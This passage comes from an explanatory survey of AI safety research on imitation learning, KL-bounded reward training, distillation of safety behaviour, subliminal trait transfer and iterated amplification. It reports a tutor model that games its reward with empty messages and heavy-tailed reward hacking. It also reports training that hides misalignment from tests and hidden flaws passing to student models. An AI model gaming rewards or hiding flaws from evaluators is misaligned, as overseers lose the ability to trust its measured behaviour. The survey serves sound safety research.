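The largest q that satisfies this approaches zero as p does. The student can make a bad event more likely by a factor of at most 1 + θ per step, and the limit on θ³ keeps the product of these factors finite. But that limit holds only on average, and in an unlucky run the student may ask far more questions than usual. The proof has to allow for the bad event happening in exactly those runs.

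For the travel agent there are 17 possible actions (16 combinations of features, and doing nothing), w is 1/531,441 and α is 10⁻¹⁴. This gives

s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

The limit on questions is therefore useless here, because the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. In the safety inequality, q can be as high as 1 unless p is below

exp(−6 × 10¹⁹),

a decimal point followed by about 27 quintillion zeros. No event in the simulation has a probability that low without being impossible. Even the least likely sequence of requests and recommendations that could occur with the agent in charge has a probability of at least exp(−235,000).

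A larger α doesn't make the bound useful. With α = 10⁻⁸, the true model would have up to a 0.5% chance of dropping out, and the exponent would still be about 6 × 10¹³. Replacing the theoretical limit on questions with the measured one wouldn't be enough either. If the values of θ add up to 487, the factors of 1 + θ could still multiply to as much as e⁴⁸⁷, or about 10²¹¹.

The guarantee is strong for impossible events, though. If the agent would never send a particular client to a restaurant without a Michelin star, the true model assigns that a probability of zero, and so does the student. This can fail only if the true model drops off the list, which has a probability of at most α/w, or about five in a billion. The bound doesn't depend on the enormous number s.

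### Is the real teacher on the list?

The true teacher has to be one of the models, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. If all the models are wrong in the same way, they will agree and the student won't ask. Suppose all the models predict that the owner forwards invoices to the accountant, but the owner would never forward one from a particular supplier. The student would then forward that invoice without asking.

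One way to include the true teacher is to consider every program that runs within a certain time and give a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. But α has to be smaller than the true teacher's weight w, so s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, and each additional bit in the teacher's program multiplies s by 16. A description of a person's judgement would surely take far more than a few dozen bits. Asking the teacher many questions at the start can help, because each answer that half of the models failed to predict roughly doubles the weight of the rest. This helps less if the models differ only in situations that haven't come up yet.

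The stronger results also require an action to have the same effect no matter who chose it. This might not hold if, for example, a client reacts differently after finding out that a machine picked the restaurant.

Nobody can run this method with all possible programs because there are too many to compare. The travel agent's half a million models are manageable because each feature can be learned separately. The teacher also has to be available and answer quickly enough for the task. An assistant can leave a court summons in the inbox until the evening, but a drone can't wait several seconds for its next thrust command.

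### Close to a copy, far from the original

Developers of language models often limit drift from a copy of the people they trust instead of from the people themselves. They first train a base model to predict text that people wrote. Then they train it further, rewarding good answers and penalizing it for moving too far from the original base model. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, describes this penalty as part of the standard recipe for learning from human feedback. Training on rewards that a computer can check, such as correct answers in mathematics, also uses limits of this kind but follows different practices.

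The base model is itself only an imitation of people, and Cohen and colleagues show how much this matters with an example in their 2024 paper on reward training. Suppose a person never deletes the database, and the base model deletes it 0.5% of the time. KL(person‖base model) is only 0.005 nats, so by the usual measure of training the base model is an excellent copy. If the student behaves exactly like the base model, KL(student‖base model) is zero, but KL(student‖person) is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't guarantee that two things close to a third are close to each other.

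In an unfamiliar situation, a model that predicts what a person will do can't rule out that the person would delete the database, so it should give deletion a small probability. This becomes a problem when reward training raises that probability.

### What a new event makes possible

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that uses every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists often use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

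For any event that has never happened before, such as the first email in Welsh, every program that could describe the trusted person has a longer version that behaves identically until the event happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. The longer version needs Δ additional bits to encode the event, the reward, a number that determines when the program stops searching for a better plan, and a fixed amount of code for the search itself.

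The longer program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until a Welsh email arrives, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. When it does arrive, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight is still on programs that switch to pursuing the reward. The predictor therefore gives each sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward seeker does, and

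KL(reward seeker‖predictor) ≤ Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

(The printed theorem gives a slightly looser limit of 1.44Δ.) If Δ were 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats would let the student pursue the reward without further restraint. The mathematics student in the previous section was about 480 nats from its teacher over 10,000 tokens. The predictor on its own would practically never switch, because 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is less than one in 10³⁰, and only training on reward would make the switch likely.

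The student can also wait for a new event. Imitating the predictor until then uses almost none of its KL budget, so it can use the rest when something new happens.

More training data barely helps. New events take longer to describe as more things happen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Part of the reason is that reaching a new time step counts as a new event, and even a very late step, such as the trillionth, can be very easy to describe.

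Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, because even if the base model copied the person perfectly, the student could sometimes take a highly rewarded action that the person never would.

### The tutor that stopped talking

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had one copy of Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art, play a tutor and another copy play the pupil. An automatic program scored how positive the pupil's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the tutor received the scores as its reward. Each chat was 256 tokens long. They capped the tutor's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others. They built this limit into the design of the network because an ordinary penalty had not worked. Once the tutor found a very rewarding strategy, the penalty was too small to matter,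 and a larger penalty prevented the tutor from learning at all.

With 20 nats, the tutor learned to send empty messages. The pupil then sent empty replies, and the scoring program gave each one a neutral 0.5. The tutor also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies and so more reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the original model also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it added almost no divergence.

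With a budget of 10 nats, the tutor used nearly all of it on the same strategy, which it managed some of the time. One of the four runs with this budget earned much less reward, and Cohen and colleagues left it out.

They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of chats:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model or 20 nats | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
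| Original model or 10 nats | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 10 nats or 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

If a student shows a behaviour in every chat, it can be within 10 nats of people's behaviour only if people show that behaviour in at least one in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real tutors keep answering with silence that often. So the student was probably further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that had learned to predict them. The argument is rough because the 10-nat tutor wasn't always silent, and nobody counted the silent tutors in the data.

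Doubling the length of the chats without increasing the total budget halved the permitted divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Once the tutor had used the divergence needed to switch to empty replies, it could keep giving them for as long as the chat went on.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that a student can move a predictor into a simple and unusual pattern with little penalty. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple to describe, and a single reward with an obvious loophole can't show how often that is true. Both models are also far less capable than current ones.

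### Measuring drift from the cautious copy

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest measuring the student's divergence from the cautious imitator of 2022 instead of from an ordinary predictor. As long as the true model is on the list, the cautious imitator never acts on its own with a higher probability than the teacher's. KL(student‖copy) averages the logarithm of student(a)/copy(a), and a smaller denominator can only make this larger. Therefore

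KL(student‖teacher) ≤ KL(student‖cautious copy),

and a student that keeps within its budget for the copy also keeps within it for the teacher.

For the email assistant, the averaged model gives deletion a probability of 5%, so a student that always deleted the email would be only ln 20 ≈ 3 nats away from that model. The cautious copy gives deletion a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows the student to delete the email on its own.

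A drawback is that the cautious copy may give every action very little probability, and then any choice would exceed the drift limit. The student must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally to ask a person. Limiting drift from human behavior might also keep a very capable system from using good strategies that no person would think of.

The remedy fully protects only against things the teacher would never do. For anything the teacher might do once in a million runs, the KL inequality from the previous section still applies, and a KL divergence of 10 nats would allow the student to do it in up to 76% of its runs.

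### Rewards with extreme errors

Even a KL limit measured from the right policy may fail if the reward is sometimes wildly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into the true value of an answer and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. In that case, some student can reach any target for average reward while staying as close to the base model as you like.

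Suppose the student picks answers whose error is above some large number t with a probability of 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the base model. This adds at least roughly 10 to its average reward. How much divergence this takes depends on how often the base model produces such answers:

| Error above t | How often the student produces it | KL if the base model's chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the base model's chance is e^(−t) (light tail) |
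|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.00029 nats | 10 nats |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.00000043 nats | 10 nats |

With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The student almost always gives ordinary answers, so people get no more value from it than from the base model, but its measured reward is much higher. A limit on the ratio between the two policies would prevent this. In the second row, the student makes the extreme answers ten trillion times as likely, which a quantilizer could do only if its s were below one in ten trillion.

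Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty eventually makes the answers as valuable as you like, provided the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true value. A strange answer that gets a high reward by mistake may well be worse than an average one.

In tests of two open reward models on tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some written by a language model, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. The tests also included a search for sequences with unusually high rewards. A student that used the highest-reward sequence found 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A more powerful search might find worse cases. Developers can also prevent this failure by capping the reward, although a stock-trading agent would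 then have no reason to prefer larger gains beyond the cap.

The silent tutor and the heavy-tailed failure need separate solutions. An upper limit on the reward would not have helped the silent tutor, whose reward for each reply was already between 0 and 1. Its reward was moderately wrong about a behaviour that the base model could easily continue. A cautious copy would not prevent the heavy-tailed failure if the teacher itself produces the extreme answers on very rare occasions.

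### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues considered it an open question how to approximate the cautious imitator with a realistic amount of computation. Some later methods use part of the idea.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of models with a measure of distance between situations. Before taking an action, the student finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the teacher chose that action. If that situation is further away than a threshold, the student asks again. It doesn't have to compute weights, and it gets no feedback except the teacher's answers.

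The proof by Plaut and colleagues assumes that what the teacher does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the teacher's action from situation s′ in situation s changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. With a naive measure of distance, two delete commands that differ only by a stray space break this assumption. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good measure would put the two commands far apart, and that the student only has to recognise unfamiliar situations. This is still a demanding requirement, because someone has to supply a measure that gets such cases right.

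Under this and some standard assumptions, including that the teacher belongs to a known and fairly simple class of policies, the student does almost as well as the teacher in the long run and asks less and less often. If n numbers describe a situation and the student works for T steps, the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps requires about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 250,000 for n = 4 and 560,000 for n = 11. The total extra risk of catastrophe shrinks as T grows, because a longer run allows more questions and a stricter threshold. But for n = 4, halving the limit on this risk requires about 1,000 times as many steps. As with the proofs that cover the state space with training points, the guarantee requires a very large number of questions and steps in high dimensions.

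### Comparing several models

Another option is to use a few trained models in place of all possible ones. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) pick one of k models at random, sample an answer from it, and calculate the probability that each model would produce that answer. They accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. Otherwise they try again, and after R rejections they return no answer.

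When s = 1 and R = 1, the system gives each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. This matches the third step of the cautious imitator, except that the system abstains instead of asking. In general, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million, then with s = 2 and R = 4 the combined risk is at most four in a million, however dangerous the third model is.

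In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture it made. The method never returned one of those pictures. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because the dangerous source gave its own pictures a probability of 1 and the other two sources did not.

Long texts are harder because even two harmless models rarely give similar probabilities to the same 1,000 words. If a student applies the lowest-probability rule to each token and asks for help on 1% of them, its chance of finishing 1,000 tokens without asking is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies consensus sampling so that it returns one of the rejected answers instead of abstaining. This makes the system more useful when no teacher is available, but it also removes the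 points where the system could have asked a teacher for help.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains an ensemble of networks on slightly altered copies of the same recordings to estimate where the teacher's behaviour is uncertain. It then makes the student's actions more varied in those places, so that later reward training has a wider range of actions to learn from. A cautious student would instead use the same estimates to decide when to request help.

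The lowest-probability rule works much better for short answers than for long texts. Suppose three fast models judge whether an agent may run a command and give approval probabilities of 99%, 98% and 30%. The rule approves the command 30% of the time, refuses it 1% of the time and passes it to the slow overseer the other 69%. If all three models had learned from the same examples and shared the same blind spot, they might all have given 99%, and the overseer would almost never have seen the command. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to recommend ensembles where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

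## How far do distilled language models drift in practice?

The KL inequality limits how dangerous a student could be, but real students may be far below that limit. To check, researchers usually give a model harmful requests before and after distillation and measure the share it carries out, called its *harmful compliance*. This is a rougher measure than drift, because a student and a teacher with the same rate may be complying with different requests.

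### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three pairs of chat models on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 or 3 billion, and the students had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Half of the training loss came from the reference answers in the data and half from the teacher's probabilities.

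The damage depended on the *chat template*, the special markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Each student trained on the same text either with or without these markers. The table gives the test on which each student's harmful compliance rose most:

| Student and test | Before | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion (HarmBench) | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
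| Gemma, 2 billion (SORRY-Bench) | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion (HarmBench) | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The teacher may have contributed little to this. When Gemma and Qwen trained on the reference answers alone, with the template, their rates rose to 53.2% and 31.9%, slightly higher than with distillation. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%).

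Llama's rate rose sharply when the teacher and student used the same format, even if that format was plain text. It hardly changed when only the student used the template (13.4%) or only the teacher did (11.4%). Budathoki and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the loss to the template on the student's side.

They suggest distilling without the template and restoring it for actual use. This helped on the tests above, where every student answered with its template in place. But when Gemma answered without the template, its harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after distillation without the template. The student had therefore drifted in a format that the main test didn't cover. Distilling without the template also taught the students less. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 when it trained with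 the template.

### A safe teacher and less safe students

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied distillation on safety data in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained three smaller models on OpenAI's o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other requests, also in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. The teacher's harmful compliance rate on this test was 3.1%.

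| Student | Before | Trained on all the answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase in the second column could be chance, but the other two increases recurred when the researchers repeated the training. Gemma started 1.9 percentage points above its teacher and ended 18.5 points above it, so training it to imitate the teacher made it less like the teacher on this measure. Larger students, with up to 14 billion parameters, also got worse.

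Much of the loss of safety seems to come from the teacher's more sophisticated answers. About a third of them were "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of a controversial piece of history. These answers were safe, but a student that imitates them may learn to engage with such topics without learning where to stop. Removing the boundary cases made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, though Gemma still ended up less safe. The cleaned data set was also smaller, so some of the improvement may come from less training.

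All three students still lost between 5 and 8 percentage points on a school mathematics test after the full training on the cleaned data, and they did about as badly after training on simple refusals. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a network learned before.

### Does on-policy distillation work better?

Zhang and colleagues trained their student models only on the teacher's own answers. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the student instead wrote the text and the teacher graded every token. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten harmful material in its training data from the start. The student was an ordinary model of the same size.

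All the models also received standard safety training. Shang and colleagues then trained each one further on school mathematics, since even harmless training can weaken refusals, and measured average harmful compliance on four tests before and after:

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, standard safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
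| Student, distilled on the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, distilled on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

Before the mathematics training, the two distilled students had indistinguishable safety scores. Afterwards, one carried out three times as many harmful requests as the other. The student that had trained on its own text was also far more capable than its teacher, which is unusual for distillation and makes the method attractive.

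The student's own text may not have made the difference. Shang and colleagues minimised KL(student‖teacher) when the student wrote the text and KL(teacher‖student) when the teacher wrote it, so the comparison changes both the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence.

The benefit also shrank in harder conditions. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters reached 11.9% after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% with standard safety training alone. When harmful examples made up 10% of the later training data, the original student's harmful compliance on another test was 51%, compared with 57% without distillation. At 20%, distillation no longer helped, while the teacher's rate was still only 23%, so the student's refusals were much easier to undo than those of the teacher it had learned to imitate.

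### Hidden abilities behind matching answers

Two models can give nearly the same answers and still differ in what a little more training brings out. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another with the same architecture on English only. The second model represented the ideal result of *unlearning*, which means removing an unwanted ability (here Korean) from a trained model.

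Lee and colleagues then distilled the English-only model into two students, one initialized from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero. But when the researchers trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student improved much faster than the teacher. The randomly initialized student learned about as slowly as the teacher.

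Both students would have met any error budget based on KL for these texts. The bilingual student's weights still encoded Korean, and distillation had only kept it out of the student's output.

Developers can suppress a dangerous ability in a model and then distil that model into a randomly initialised network, so that the student learns only what the teacher still shows. Lee and colleagues found this much harder to reverse than suppression alone. Distilling into a new network takes a lot of compute, so they also tried adding noise to the suppressed model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute.

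Shang and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model by distilling into it a teacher that had never seen such material. After further training on mathematics, the student's accuracy on a test of this knowledge rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, compared with a rise from 28.1% to 36.3% for a standard unlearning method. Training on mathematics is a much weaker test than training on the subject the model was meant to forget, so this result need not contradict Lee and colleagues, even though the student did not start from random weights.

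### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

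The explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. The numbers it writes depend on w₁ + w₂, and its preference for cats depends on w₁. Raising the teacher's w₁ by 1 strengthens the preference and also shifts the numbers. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to match those numbers has to raise w₁ + w₂ by 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, because they affect the numbers equally, so w₁ goes up by 0.5 and the student acquires half the teacher's increase in preference. If the preference depended on w₁ − w₂ instead, the same training would not change it.

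Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let a be the list of small changes to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J describe how a model's outputs on the training inputs respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Ja. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by s = cJᵀJa, where c is a positive step size. Therefore

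s · a = c‖Ja‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. If the teacher took a small gradient step towards some goal, the student moves towards the same goal, or at least not away from it.

As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, this is guaranteed only for the first small step of training. But the effect can be large in practice. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which used a network that classifies handwritten digits and also has extra outputs that serve no purpose. A student that copied only the extra outputs, on images of random noise, learned to recognise digits without seeing one.

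Transfer is much stronger and more common when teacher and student share starting weights, but it can happen without shared weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students under different settings and counted a transfer whenever a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, transfer occurred in 97% of runs, and the preference typically increased by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, and the typical increase was 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced this transfer but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student began as the same model.

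Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights, but not when they trained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer with full training in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf 50% of the time under the prompt used in training but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training.

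Subliminal learning does no harm if the teacher is trustworthy, since it only makes the student more like the teacher. It is a problem when the teacher has a hidden flaw, because developers may be unable to filter the flaw out by reading the training data. Redwood Research raised this possibility for misaligned teachers. However, a preference for wolves that disappears when the prompt changes is very different from a lasting intention to deceive.

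### Turning slow safety judgements into fast classifiers

A student that only has to decide whether a request is harmful has an easier job than one that has to answer it. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts. This took less than eight hours on a small graphics card. They trained students of several sizes on these labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that the teacher had not labelled:

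| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Time per prompt without a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | seconds |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed version) |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The Qwen student's totals are impressively close to its teacher's for a model a sixteenth of the size, but its drift could still be large. The teacher missed 1,520 harmful prompts and the student missed 1,683. If the student missed everything the teacher did plus 163 more, the two disagree on 2.8% of harmful prompts. If they missed entirely different prompts, they disagree on 56%. Even in the best case, the student approved prompts the teacher would have blocked, amounting to at least 2.8% of all harmful prompts, so it would fail a one-sided budget of 1%.

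A low average loss would also have been a poor guide during training, because about two thirds of the training prompts were safe and a student could do fairly well by approving almost everything. To counteract this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the rarer, harmful categories more weight. Without the extra weight, one of their smallest students blocked 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%.

Other small classifiers have done well. In *HarmAug* (2024), a student with 435 million parameters performed about as well as safety models with over 7 billion, after training on data expanded with harmful prompts that another model wrote. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained classifiers on the same data with and without written reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. Safety judgements may rarely need slow thought, or, as Na suggests, current tests may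 be too easy for reasoning to help.

A fast student is most likely to fall short on unfamiliar inputs. In *Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (2025), an example from outside safety, a small classifier took 3 milliseconds to do what its teacher did in 1,485. It agreed with the teacher 99.1% of the time in the main test but only 92% of the time on 100 real questions from other sources. Because the sample is small, the true rate of disagreement on such questions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, but even 4% is well above the 0.9% in the main test.

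Some newer systems therefore use slow judgement only for difficult cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) checks requests against policies that may be new to it, and writes out its reasoning only when it predicts that a case is hard. This saves time, but if it confidently mistook a hard case for an easy one, it would skip the reasoning that case needed. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, a quick first verdict can become "overly sticky", so that even when the system goes on to reason, the reasoning merely justifies that verdict. To counter this, its later training rewards the final answer without reinforcing the first verdict.

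### Passing the test without learning the lesson

Developers who find a safety problem can train on similar cases until it disappears from their tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests whose fictional scenarios tempted it to act unethically. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

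Generating responses under extra instructions about ethics, then deleting the instructions before training, gave better results. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with better guidance. The responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and the rate fell to 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on cases like those in the test almost solved the problem on the test itself, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect, because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the cause.

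Training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. With 3 million tokens of these, the model did as well on the original tests as with 85 million tokens of the imitation cases, and it did better in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

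An overseer's student could have the same problem. If its developers train it on the kinds of cases they use to measure drift, the measured drift may fall while the student remains unreliable elsewhere. The audits help because they differ from the training data, though Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that these cover only a finite set of failures.

Tests like these can't establish a worst case either, because no solver can search all possible texts for the largest error. They also can't rule out rare failures. If a student had blocked all 5,761 harmful prompts in the classifier test, the result would rule out failure rates above 0.08% with 99% confidence, and only for prompts of the same kind.

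Most of the tests also consist of one request and one response, but an agent makes many decisions in a row, and each affects the next. A student that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions would look excellent in any of the tables above, but it could easily make that mistake during a single long task.

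## Do errors build up when distillation is repeated?

Each student discussed so far copied one fixed teacher. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, each student helps form the next teacher, so a mistake in one round can affect all later rounds.

### How a student becomes part of its next teacher

The proposal is for tasks too large for one person to do or check, such as protecting a big computer network. Each round has two steps:

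1. *Amplification* gives a trusted person extra time and several copies of the current AI as assistants. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person splits the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact. The assistants work on these parts, and the person combines their answers.
2. *Distillation* trains a new AI to give the team's answer directly, in much less time.

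The new AI replaces the old assistants, and the next round begins. At first the assistants are useless and the person does all the work. After many rounds, the hope is that the AI answers as an enormous team of such people would.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used a similar cycle. A slow search through possible moves improved on a fast network's choices, and the network then learned to predict the search's result. But the rules of Go determine who won each game, so the program had an outside check on its mistakes. In Christiano's scheme, the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits up questions and combines the results.

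In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A short program that split up the questions stood in for the person. The students learned almost as fast as students trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program had to show how to split questions only tens of thousands of times, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Errors evidently didn't grow out of control, but the program never split a question badly, and a person sometimes would. OpenAI described the idea as "in its very early stages".

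A small follow-up, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, made the overseer fail some of the time. The student became more reliable than its overseer, presumably because random mistakes are harder to learn than a regular pattern. The author warns that such a small experiment yields few insights.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also examined chains of overseers, but without distillation. Each overseer checks a somewhat stronger system, which then becomes the next overseer. In the numerical examples, the chance of success was below 52% when the system to be checked was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage would score about 91% of the points.

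### Why a team can fail more often than its members

Suppose an AI gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the person consults ten copies of it. If one harmful answer is enough to spoil the result, the team fails 9.6% of the time. A student that copies the team perfectly also fails 9.6% of the time. A team of ten such students fails 63% of the time, and the team after that fails almost always. The drift is zero in every round, so no error budget would prevent this.

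Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*, in which several copies work on the same question and vote. Let e be the probability that a copy is wrong. If three copies make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. With e = 1%, that is only 0.03%. Now let d be the error that distillation adds in each round. The error rate of the next generation is then

e′ = 3e² − 2e³ + d.

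This recursion is only an illustration, because real copies don't err independently and d would vary from round to round. It does show how a budget for repeated distillation could work. The error rate stays the same from one round to the next when e′ = e, or

d = e(1 − e)(1 − 2e).

As e rises from zero, the right side reaches a maximum of about 0.096 at e = 0.21. A low, stable error rate therefore exists only if d is below about 9.6%:

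| Error added per round (d) | Error rate settles at | Provided it starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 39.5% |
| 9% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| 10% | Never; even from zero, it passes 50% in round 35 | – |

After one round of distillation, the Gemma student trained on o1-mini's safety answers was 18.5 percentage points less safe than its teacher, which exceeds a budget of 9.6%.

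The budget is also much smaller if voting has to make up for the errors that amplification adds. If each task needs ten votes and one wrong vote spoils it, d has to be below about 0.85%, and the first AI has to be wrong less than 3.5% of the time. Christiano argues that voting can more than offset the added errors if the error rate starts small enough, because voting roughly squares a small error rate, while splitting up a task only multiplies it by a constant.

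### When all the copies make the same mistake

Copies of one network are likely to share many of their mistakes. Suppose that on a share c of questions, the three copies always give the same answer, right or wrong. A share c of the errors is then common to all of them, and voting can't remove it:

e′ = ce + (1 − c)(3e² − 2e³) + d

The limit on d falls to about 0.096(1 − c). With c = 0.9, it is 0.96%, a tenth of what it was. If each round added an error of 0.5%, the total error would then settle at 6.1% instead of 0.51%. If all errors were common, every round would add d to the total.

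When a task needs ten votes, the common errors alone multiply a small error rate by about 10c per round. If more than a tenth of the errors are common, the rate therefore grows however accurate the distillation is. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the parts of a task should be easier than the whole and the copies may make fewer mistakes on them.

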